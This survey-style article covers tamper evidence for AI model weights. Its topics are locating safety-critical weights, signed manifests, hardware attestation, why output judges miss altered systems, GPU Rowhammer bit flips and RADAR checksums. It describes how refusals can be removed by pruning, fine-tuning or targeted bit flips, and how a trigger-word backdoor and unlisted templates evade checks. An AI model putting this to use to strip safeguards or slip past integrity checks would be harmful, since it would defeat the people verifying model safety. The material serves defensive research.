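# Tamper-evident AI models: detecting changes to safety-critical weights

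## What a tamper-evident model is and which weights matter for safety

A tamper-evident AI model is one whose weights nobody can change without leaving a sign that someone else can check. The term comes from packaging. A seal on a medicine bottle doesn't stop anyone from opening it, but the next person can see if it has been broken. With AI models, the concern is mostly safety. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training works by changing the weights, so anyone who can modify the weights can weaken or remove its effect.

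The *weights* of a neural network, also called its parameters, are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. When a user sends a prompt, the computer works through the network layer by layer, producing intermediate results called *activations*. These differ from prompt to prompt, but the weights stay fixed. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, and can teach it to refuse or to stop refusing. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This changes nearly every stored number, but the model usually behaves much as before.

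A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. A hash therefore shows only whether two files are identical. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) points out that hashes fail on legitimate variants such as quantised or converted copies. Such benign changes are a persistent problem, because a check that catches every change also raises an alarm over a routine format conversion.

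### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-proof

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines "tampering" as any modification of a model's weights or internal representations that can undermine its safeguards. A *tamper-resistant* model makes harmful changes difficult or costly, whether or not anybody notices them. Security engineers already distinguish resistance from detection. G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* page, for example, reproduces a US government control that calls for "tamper resistance and/or tamper detection" in systems during distribution and use.

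A model can be tamper-evident without being tamper-resistant, and vice versa. A model file with a published hash is easy to alter, but checking the hash easily reveals the change. A model hardened against fine-tuning may resist changes for a while, then be altered without leaving any evidence.

*Tamper-proof* would mean that nobody can make the change, and no open-weight model is close to that. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 models, five of which had defences added by other researchers. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under the remaining attack that made it most harmful.

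### The parts of a check

A check can measure the model file, the weights in memory, the model's answers, its activations, or a record of the computation that produced an answer. A *white-box* check can read the weights or activations, while a *black-box* check can read only the answers. Every check compares its measurement with a *reference value*, a trusted record taken from the original model. The person or program that makes the comparison is the *verifier*.

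*RFC 9334* describes an architecture for remote attestation (one computer proving its state to another) with three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Separating these roles is useful for AI models because different parties often run the model, judge it and depend on it.

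The verifier has to be outside the control of anyone who might modify the weights. Suppose a company runs a model on its own server, along with a program that hashes the weights each morning and reports "unchanged". If the person who altered the weights also administers the server, the report can't be trusted, because that person controls the program, the stored reference value and the copy of the weights that the program reads. Better hashing does not fix this. Someone else has to control at least the reference value and the comparison, and there has to be some reason to believe that the weights being hashed are the ones the model is using. That last condition is the hardest to meet when the model runs on a stranger's machine.

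### Four people who might change the weights

A supply-chain attacker replaces the model somewhere between the developer and the user. In Messenger's threat model, the swap can happen in a registry (a site from which people download models), in a delivery network or during the download itself, and the substitute can keep the correct name. Messenger also includes insiders who alter a deployed model and developers who pick up a modified copy by mistake. In most of these cases, the downloader or the deploying company could receive a warning, because they have the file, want to know whether it was changed, and can get a reference value from the original developer. Insiders are harder to guard against, because the check has to be controlled by someone they cannot overrule.

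An attacker who corrupts memory changes the weights after the computer has loaded them, leaving the file on disk unchanged. Changing single bits this way is a *bit-flip attack*. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) compares such faults with jailbreak prompts, which are inputs worded to get past a model's refusals. A jailbreak has to work anew each time, but a fault in the weights persists through every later use of the model, including planning steps that an AI agent's user never sees. The paper's experiments simulated altered weights rather than producing physical faults. Karamat and Chamon also caution that a small percentage of a 7B model is still millions of weights, far more than a practical hardware attack would aim to change. The machine's operator could receive the warning, but only from a check that runs again after loading, because a check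 at download time would already have passed.

Tampering by a dishonest hosting provider is difficult to detect. The provider runs the model on its own hardware and sells access, so it could swap in a cheaper or altered version. A warning would naturally go to a customer or an outside auditor, but both see only the model's answers, and the provider sees every question they send.

Someone can also download open weights and alter their own copy. Hossain and colleagues note that people redistribute and adapt open-weight models without oversight, so the original developer cannot step in. The practice is common. Messenger cites a study that counted 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that modified models complied with 74–80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. If the altered copy goes back online, the platform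 or the next person to download it could receive a warning. If it stays on the owner's computer, only the person who changed it can run a check, so tamper evidence doesn't help. This is one reason some researchers train models to fail when somebody alters them.

### How researchers locate safety-critical weights

*Safety-critical weights* are those that, when changed, most affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Repeatedly checking billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so it matters whether the safety-critical ones are grouped together.

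A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the weights in its *value matrix* shape what content it passes along. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. A *dense* model uses all its weights on every piece of text. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model has many MLPs, called experts, in a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each position.

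Much of the current work builds on *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). They studied two Llama-2 chat models using methods from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. One of their scores multiplies a weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They computed the score on harmful requests paired with refusals and again on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high on the first set but not on the second.

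Deleting the top safety weights without the subtraction destroyed refusals in the 7B model, but it also lowered average accuracy on six ordinary tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. With the subtraction, deleting under 3% of the weights raised the *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests that the model complies with) close to 100%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. A parallel analysis of the directions along which each weight matrix acts gave a similar figure, about 2.5%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) summarizes later studies of individual neurons as placing safety in less than 1% of parameters.

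### The Expected Safety Impact score

In April 2026 Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that measures safety more directly. They start from the model's expected safety value, S(θ), where θ stands for all the weights. It is the average safety rating of the model's responses to harmful prompts, and the rating is the probability, according to a second "judge" model, that a response is safe. For small changes, the effect on S is approximately a sum over the weights:

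ΔS ≈ Σᵢ (∂S/∂θᵢ) · Δθᵢ

A weight can therefore matter because S is sensitive to it or because it tends to move a long way. The Expected Safety Impact, or ESI, multiplies the two:

ESI(θᵢ) = | σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ |

Here σ is a standard deviation, used as a proxy for how far the weight is likely to move. Older scores in effect treated all weights as moving equally, or in proportion to their size. Qi and colleagues compute σ from a single saved copy of the model, where each weight has only one value, so they have to calculate it over a group of weights. They justify including σ by arguing that weights in different modules and layers follow different distributions.

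The procedure has five steps:

1. Feed the model harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public test set.
2. Have the judge model rate each response.
3. Compute the gradient of the average rating with respect to every weight. Text comes in discrete pieces, which block gradients, so the researchers replace each piece with a smooth blend over the vocabulary and map the model's vocabulary onto the judge's.
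4. Compute σ.
5. Multiply, rank, and label the top slice, for example 1%, as safety-critical.

To test the ranking, they added random noise to the top 1% of weights and measured attack success on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. They did the same with randomly chosen weights and with the top 1% under four older scores. The figures are attack success rates, given as percentages.

| Model | Type | Unaltered | Random 1% | Best older score | ESI 1% |
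|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | dense | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B | dense | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | 9.1 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

The random column is the control, and its nearly flat values rule out the idea that any damage to 1% of a model breaks its refusals. A response counted only if it fully carried out the harmful request, so gibberish from a broken model would not have counted. Using a different judge model to compute ESI changed the Llama3-8B result by only 0.2 points.

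In dense models, many of the high-scoring weights are in the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers, especially the value matrices. In MoE models, many are instead in the MLP experts of the late layers.

### How firm is the map?

Other measures locate safety-critical weights elsewhere. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an expert as safety-critical if successful jailbreaks activate it more often than refused requests do. In OLMoE, a 16-layer MoE model, 86–96% of the experts selected during training lay in the first four layers and none lay beyond layer 5, which is nearly the opposite of the ESI result. The selected experts did affect safety. After the model had been retrained to resist jailbreaks, restoring their old values cut the share of harmless responses from 1.00 to 0.31, compared with 0.92 after restoring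 the same number of random experts. But the average difference in activation was similar across all 16 layers, and batch-to-batch variation pushed the selection towards the early ones. The two teams studied different models and asked different questions, so both may be right. In a 7B Llama-2 model, Karamat and Chamon found the strongest concentration in one component of the MLPs, with a smaller contribution from attention.

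*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a method finds the same weights when the example prompts change. The researchers ran each of four published methods on ten sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap as the number of items found in all ten runs divided by the number found in any, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. Most results fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and they dropped further after the researchers removed weights that also served ordinary tasks. For one neuron-level method on Llama-3-8B, overlap fell from 0.58 to 0.19. They could not reproduce the fourth method, which works on whole layers.

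Li and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not identify a stable safety region. That seems right about the region's edges, which depend on which harms the researcher sampled, but perhaps a little harsh about its core. Ten-way overlap is a demanding measure. Ten random picks of 1% of the weights would share almost none, whereas the gradient-based method scored 0.29 at that size on Llama-2-7B, so it keeps selecting some of the same weights.

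Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that safety can be separated from a model's other abilities. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, and found that later harmful fine-tuning used those directions no more than useful fine-tuning did. Keeping only those directions strengthened whatever the fine-tuning was teaching, whether mathematics or harmful compliance, and removing them lowered harmfulness and usefulness together. The result concerns linear directions rather than individual weights, so it does not directly contradict the pruning experiments, but it suggests that many "safety" weights are influential in general rather than specific to safety.

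### What concentration would and would not allow

If a small, known set of weights produced most of a model's refusals, a verifier could check that set often and the rest rarely. An 8B model at 16 bits per weight takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 1% of its weights take up about 160 megabytes. Checking that 1% would reduce the reading time by less than these sizes suggest, because ESI picks out individual weights scattered across many matrices and memory is faster to read in blocks. Karamat and Chamon name selective integrity protection of safety-sensitive regions as future work. Qi and colleagues use their score for training rather than checking. One of their methods updates only the critical weights to make a model safer, and another freezes them while the model learns a new task.

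Guarding only those weights is not enough, because a model can lose safety even if they are undamaged. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the top-ranked safety weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and then fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions with no harmful content. The table gives the resulting attack success rates.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
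| 0% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped when the fine-tuning was very light, but hardly at all otherwise. The frozen weights stayed the same in every run, so a check of only those weights would have found no change in a model that complied with nearly nine in ten harmful requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new ways around the original safety mechanism.

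Qi and colleagues got better results from freezing weights. They trained Llama3-8B on news classification, medical questions and school mathematics, changing only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. HarmBench attack success rose by about one point across the three tasks, compared with 9 to 11 points when a random 10% of the weights were trained. An attacker trying to remove a model's safeguards would not be limited to those weights or to such tasks.

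ESI is a first-order estimate, so it describes the effect of small changes to the current weights. It gives no bound on what a large, coordinated shift across millions of low-scoring weights could do. Monitoring a single internal signal can also miss a change in safety. Messenger found a fine-tuned model that complied with harmful requests even though its *refusal direction*, the direction in its activations linked to refusing, was intact. To rule out a change in safety by inspecting weights, a verifier has to check all of them.

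## Signed model files and attested loading

A cryptographic hash covers every weight in a file, so nobody has to decide which weights matter for safety. But if the hash is posted next to the download link, anyone who can replace the model on the website can probably replace the hash too. The developer can address this with a *digital signature*, which is made with a secret key and can be checked by anyone with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can make a valid signature for a different file.

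### How model signing works

In April 2025 Google, working with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models. The project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and its file format is called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends OMS and describes the procedure:

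1. The developer hashes every file in the model. Besides the weights, these include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads.
2. The developer lists the hashes in a *manifest*, a record that pairs each file with its hash, and puts the list into a standard form.
3. The developer signs the manifest and publishes the signature alongside the model.
4. The user checks the signature and decides whether to trust the person or organisation behind it.
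5. The user recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, compares them with the manifest, and loads the model only if they all match.

Signing each file separately would force users to collect and check many signatures, and the files could become mismatched. A single signed list of file hashes avoids both problems. Because each file has its own hash, a computer can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only some of them can check only those.

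The procedure protects a model only between signing and checking. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises developers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It advises users to check right after downloading and again just before loading the model into memory. Google adds that the whole scheme assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

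Someone who steals a secret key can sign anything with it. Google recommends Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to an identity, such as a developer's login, so developers have no long-lived key to store. Sigstore also records signatures in a public *transparency log* that anyone can inspect, which makes it hard to give one user a different signed model from everyone else without leaving a record.

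A signature shows who made a claim, and the claim can be about more than the file's contents. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signed claims about how a developer produced a model and about the model's properties, such as a test score. A signature doesn't prove that these claims are true, but if one turns out to be false, users know whose signatures to stop trusting.

### Adoption

Every NVIDIA model published in NGC, the company's catalogue, has carried an OMS signature since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. NVIDIA signs each version of a model as part of its publishing process. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models. The prototype signs a model automatically when its developer uploads it.

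*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that open model hubs rarely sign a whole release. Developers often sign the weights but leave out the templates, which arrange a user's message into the form the model expects, because they treat templates as ordinary code to be edited. An attacker can then change how the model behaves without altering any signed file.

### A verifier that found six altered tensors

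*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a signed manifest on a full-size language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Developers distribute a model this large as a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights split into several files called shards. The manifest ties an approved version of the model to the hash of every shard, and to any component that ships separately. Before loading, the verifier authenticates the manifest, recomputes the hashes, and rejects the checkpoint if a file is missing, extra or modified.

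The verifier accepted the original checkpoint. It rejected a copy in which the researchers had altered six tensors, and it flagged exactly those six. A shard's hash can show only that something in the shard has changed, so identifying the tensors presumably also required a finer comparison. Knowing which tensors changed would save an investigator a lot of searching.

This was one demonstration, but more trials would add little, since any changed byte gives a different hash. The limits matter more, and Fogel and colleagues state three:

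- The verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its developer signed it.
- It gives no protection if an attacker has compromised the signing system or the pipeline that builds the files.
- It does not see changes made after the check, which runtime checksums such as RADAR are meant to catch.

### The copy people run is often not the one the developer signed

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy made by a third party. The developer's signature does not cover this copy because its bytes differ from the original's. The third party could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest one can sign a tampered copy just as easily. To verify that the copy came from the original, someone has to repeat the quantisation from the signed weights and check whether the result is identical.

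Ordinary software can largely be rebuilt exactly. Liu and Tsai cite Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, where over 96% of packages came out byte-for-byte the same in repeated test builds. They also examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the process exactly. The source material was available for 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a record of the *build environment* (the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for decimal arithmetic), which GGUF has no field for.

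These details matter because the quantisation program divides the weights into blocks and searches for the scale factor that best fits each one. A slight difference in rounding can lead to a different scale factor, which changes the stored bytes.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the recipe specifying each tensor's storage precision, 7 of 8 files matched exactly on one type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. A single compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested and worsened the model's text prediction by only 0.06%. The problem therefore looks fixable, mostly through better records and an agreed setting.

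Accepting copies that are nearly identical would be riskier. Liu and Tsai found that their statistics could separate harmless rounding differences from randomly scattered edits only when the edits affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a 7B model. This threshold rises as the verifier allows for more build environments. The statistics did not detect a targeted edit at all. Exact reproduction also has a limitation, because if the full-precision weights are themselves malicious, honest quantisation will reproduce the problem.

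### Why a hash cannot tell harmless from harmful

Harmless and harmful changes both produce a mismatch, and because a hash function thoroughly scrambles its input, the mismatch reveals nothing about what changed. The usual remedy is for whoever made an authorised change to sign the new version, which the Coalition for Secure AI describes as extending the model's lineage. Users then know who changed the model but not what the change did.

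In April 2026 Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, proposed a way to prove something about the change itself. Suppose a cloud company fine-tunes a model for a customer, who wants to know that the company made only the agreed kind of change. The company wants to keep the weights secret. Call the original weights W₀, the new weights W\* and the difference between them the drift:

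Δ = W\* − W₀

The customer sets a policy that limits the drift in each part of the model. A limit can apply to the drift's overall size, the number of weights that change, or the drift's *rank*, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to build the change. Rank is a natural choice because LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute, produces low-rank changes.

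The company first publishes *commitments* to both sets of weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, fixing the contents without showing them. It then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the verifier that the drift obeys the policy and reveals nothing else about the weights. For the size limit, the proof relies on random sums:

z = r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂ + … + rₙΔₙ

Each r is +1 or −1, chosen at random. A larger drift tends to give larger values of z, so a modest number of these sums can replace a comparison of every weight. The company proves that each sum stays below a threshold.

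On a 7B model, producing the proof took 8.2 minutes and checking it took about 0.3 seconds. The proof was 3.8 megabytes, whereas a general-purpose proof of the same comparison would exceed a gigabyte. An update that exceeded a rank limit of 8 failed the check with a probability above 0.99999. If an update changed more weights than permitted, the chance of missing the excess was below one in ten billion.

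The result for the size limit is harder to accept. Shang and Chen report that the check reliably rejects any drift more than 10% over the limit, ε. But their formula for the threshold is

τ = ε√(2 log(2m/δ))

where m is the number of sums and δ is the permitted chance of error. At the error level they quote, 2⁻³⁰, the threshold is more than six times ε. A drift 10% over the limit would typically give sums of around 1.1ε, so hardly any of them would cross it. The check as published seems much less sensitive than the reported figure.

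This only partly solves the problem of benign changes. It lets a customer allow fine-tuning within bounds, which a plain hash cannot do, but the experiments did not cover quantisation or format conversion. Shang and Chen also say that their proofs do not certify safe behaviour, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect. They suggest that harmful changes tend to be larger, denser or higher in rank than ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments by Wei and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this will hold, because brief fine-tuning on harmless examples removed most of Llama-2's refusals.

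### From the file to the machine

A signature on a model file does not show that a particular computer loaded that file. *Hardware attestation* addresses this with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and its operators. The hardware produces and signs a *measurement*, a cryptographic identifier of the software inside. A remote verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's trusted keys and compares the measurement with an approved value. If the approved software checks the weights against a manifest signed by the developer before loading them, the verifier also has evidence that the machine is running the weights the developer signed.

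The Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, makes access to the model depend on such evidence. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service called a key broker holds the key. When a server requests the key, the broker sends a single-use challenge. The server's hardware returns signed evidence that includes the challenge and a measurement of the running software. The broker releases the key only if the evidence meets the conditions that the developer signed, and it encrypts the key so that only the measured software can read it.

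OPAQUE designed the standard mainly to stop customers from copying valuable models. It is also relevant to tampering because a server with modified software cannot get the key. The broker also keeps its own reference to the approved manifest, so the server's operator cannot substitute a more permissive one. This puts the reference value and the comparison outside the operator's control, as long as someone else runs the broker.

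The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the public demonstration, in which the broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. However, the demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it loaded no model weights. The accompanying 91 tests all passed, but Pogorelec notes that they also rely on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in running a large model. So far, the public can reproduce only the decision logic. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

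Even on real hardware, a measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of an approved program that contains a function for exporting the weights, which attestation would not remove. Pogorelec notes that an attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can produce valid signatures, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. Customers who see only a model's answers also need proof of which weights produced them. This problem comes up again with dishonest providers.

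### What output tests missed and a manifest caught

If checking a deployed system's identity takes this much machinery, it would be simpler to look at its answers and see whether anything seems wrong. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested how well that works. They built small AI agents out of six components, recorded a hash of each in a manifest, and then altered one component at a time. Only one of the six alterations replaced the model itself, for example by putting a 1.5B model in place of a 7B one. The others changed:

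- the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions;
- the descriptions of the tools it could use;
- the documents it retrieved;
- the record of supporting software;
- the program that edits its answers before the user sees them.

The agents completed 120 tasks under each condition in nine runs, which gave 7,560 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that each check accepted. The rules were fixed tests of whether an answer was correct, and the judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that assessed the quality of the answers.

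| Component altered | Rules | GPT-5-nano | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Model | 95.2 | 98.6 | 0 |
| System prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Tool descriptions | 92.7 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Retrieved documents | 89.0 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Software record | 97.4 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Answer editing | 61.9 | 77.4 | 0 |

On average, the rules accepted 88.6% of answers from altered systems, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Part of the increase is because GPT-5-nano accepted more answers from the unaltered system too. But the gap between altered and unaltered systems also narrowed, from 9.0 points to 5.6. This makes sense because most of the altered systems still gave good answers, and a better judge of quality recognises more of those answers as good.

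Su and colleagues also asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering. It flagged 54.0% of the answers from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt, so its suspicions were useless. A larger model might do better, but the researchers show that there is a ceiling. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' output distributions on the test questions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. After N questions, the most that any test of the outputs can gain over guessing is

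advantage ≤ N · ε

If the two systems behave identically on the test questions, ε is 0, and asking more questions of that kind will not tell them apart. The bound applies only to the kind of question being asked. In a further experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction that took effect only when a certain word appeared. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary task but gave harmful answers to 81% of the questions containing the word.

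The column of zeros for the manifest is less impressive than it looks, because every alteration changed a component whose hash was in the manifest, which made a mismatch certain. Two other tests better show how a manifest would perform in practice. When the researchers changed parts that the manifest did not list, between 33% and 78% of the outputs changed and the manifest check detected nothing. It also missed the hidden instruction when they placed it in an unlisted template. In the second test, they reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning and installed a minor software update. The manifest check flagged both changes, although the system's decisions stayed exactly the same.

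Su and colleagues recommend having someone review the change when there is a mismatch, which seems sensible. They also recommend publishing a list of what the manifest covers. Their experiments did not include an attacker who forges the manifest. A dishonest host could also falsely report the expected hashes, though hardware attestation would make this harder.

### Canary tokens answer a different question

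Some model files contain a *canary token*, which alerts the owner to unauthorised access but does not detect changes to the file. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a method that uses Pickle, a file format that can run code when someone opens the file. This is normally a security problem, and safer formats such as safetensors exist, but NVIDIA's security team used it to add code that looks up a unique internet address whenever someone loads the model. The lookup sends the owner an alert. The owner leaves the file somewhere that no authorised user would have reason to go.

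An alert means someone has opened a file they probably should not have. The token does not compare the weights with a reference value, so it cannot show whether anyone has changed them. It is unrelated to planted weights that reveal interference by changing, which researchers also call canaries.

### The duty to protect weights in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, gives the same 2028 date for the framework. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements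 in new laws through AI model weights*, reads the Act more broadly, as requiring safeguards against theft and tampering from 1 January 2027.

The framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers who break their own framework face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 2028, an independent auditor must check their compliance each year. This provision covers only unreleased weights, so it does not apply to the altered copies of open models that circulate online. The Act does not require signing, attestation or any other technique.

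A separate duty begins when the Act takes effect in 2027. Developers of models above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue, must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or injury. They must do so within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened. A developer that cannot detect changes to its weights might never have grounds for that belief.

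## RADAR: checksums on weights during inference

Once a model has passed its manifest check, its weights may stay in memory for weeks while it answers requests, and memory faults can change them. RADAR, proposed in 2021, checks the weights again each time the processor fetches them. It was built for small image classifiers, and later work has tested how much of it applies to language models.

### How weights change in memory

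A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh it many times a second. Radiation, ageing and low voltage can corrupt bits. An attacker can also corrupt them deliberately with *Rowhammer*, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and flip. The program doesn't need permission to write to those neighbouring rows, so on a shared machine it can alter a model that belongs to someone else.

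Some bit flips do far more damage than others. Many quantised models store each weight in eight bits, as a whole number from −128 to 127. Flipping the lowest bit changes the number by 1, but flipping the top bit changes it by 128, so a weight of 5 becomes −123. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, cite earlier work in which 100 random flips lowered a classifier's accuracy by less than 1%. When they used the model's gradients to choose the bits, ten flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.79% to 0.18%.

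Language models are fragile too. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found a single bit in Qwen2.5-7B whose flip raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.13 to 428,000. A failure that severe is easy to notice, but an attacker can also aim for damage that is harder to see. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) flipped 50 bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and cut its score on school mathematics from 65.7% to 7.6%, yet another model's rating of how natural its answers sounded fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100. Researchers have also shown that a small number of flips can weaken a language model's refusals while leaving its ordinary abilities largely intact.

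### Memory faults on GPUs in 2026

These attacks require an attacker to flip particular bits in real memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. Hammering four sections of the card's memory for 30 hours each flipped eight bits in total. The same tests flipped none on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 in a laptop.

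NVIDIA advised customers to turn on *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data. On these cards it can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block or detect two. That was enough to stop the attacks known at the time.

ECC is no longer enough to protect against bit flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off and found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 in the GPUHammer experiments. With so many flips, some land in the same block. They found 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss. With ECC on, their attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour, and they also used multi-bit errors to gain administrator control of the machine.

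NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but combined with settings that restrict which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. It suggests data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. NVIDIA says the memory settings can block or substantially limit the route to administrator control, although Lin and colleagues assumed in their threat model that these settings were on.

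Under the guidance, administrators should also monitor memory errors. Each ECC repair adds one to a counter that users can read, so an attack leaves some evidence even when ECC prevents the damage.

Companies usually run large models on data-centre chips, for which there is less evidence. The negative result on the A100 is only mildly reassuring because it came from the early technique, and the newer technique produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips on the A6000.

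### How RADAR computes a signature

Weights are too large to keep on the processor chip, so they travel there from main memory as the computation needs them. RADAR checks them on arrival, just before use, which leaves an attacker almost no time between the check and the computation. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Divide the weights into groups, for example of 512. The members of a group come from positions spread across the layer, which is called *interleaving*.
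2. Use a secret key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight. This is called *masking*.
3. Add up the group to get a sum, M.
4. Reduce M to a signature of two bits, S_A and S_B.
5. Compare the signature with a reference value computed from the original weights and kept in protected memory on the chip.

The two bits are

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean "round down", and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.

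Suppose a group has M = 300. Dividing by 256 and rounding down gives 1, so S_A is 1. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives 2, so S_B is 0. If a top-bit flip lowers M by 128, to 172, the same divisions give 0 and 1. The signature changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so RADAR flags the group.

A top-bit flip changes M by exactly 128, which reverses S_B, so S_B detects any odd number of top-bit flips in a group. Two flips that move M in the same direction change it by 256, which reverses S_A but not S_B.

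A two-bit checksum is much shorter than a cryptographic hash, but it is enough here because RADAR targets a particular attack. In 100 simulated attacks of ten bit flips each, Li and colleagues found that 913 of the 1,000 flips in ResNet-18 hit a top bit, as did all the flips in the smaller ResNet-20. The flips were also scattered, so a small group of weights seldom contained more than one.

### Flips that cancel

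If one top-bit flip raises M by 128 and another in the same group lowers it by 128, M stays the same and so does the signature. Li and colleagues identify this as the scheme's main weakness and use masking and interleaving to address it.

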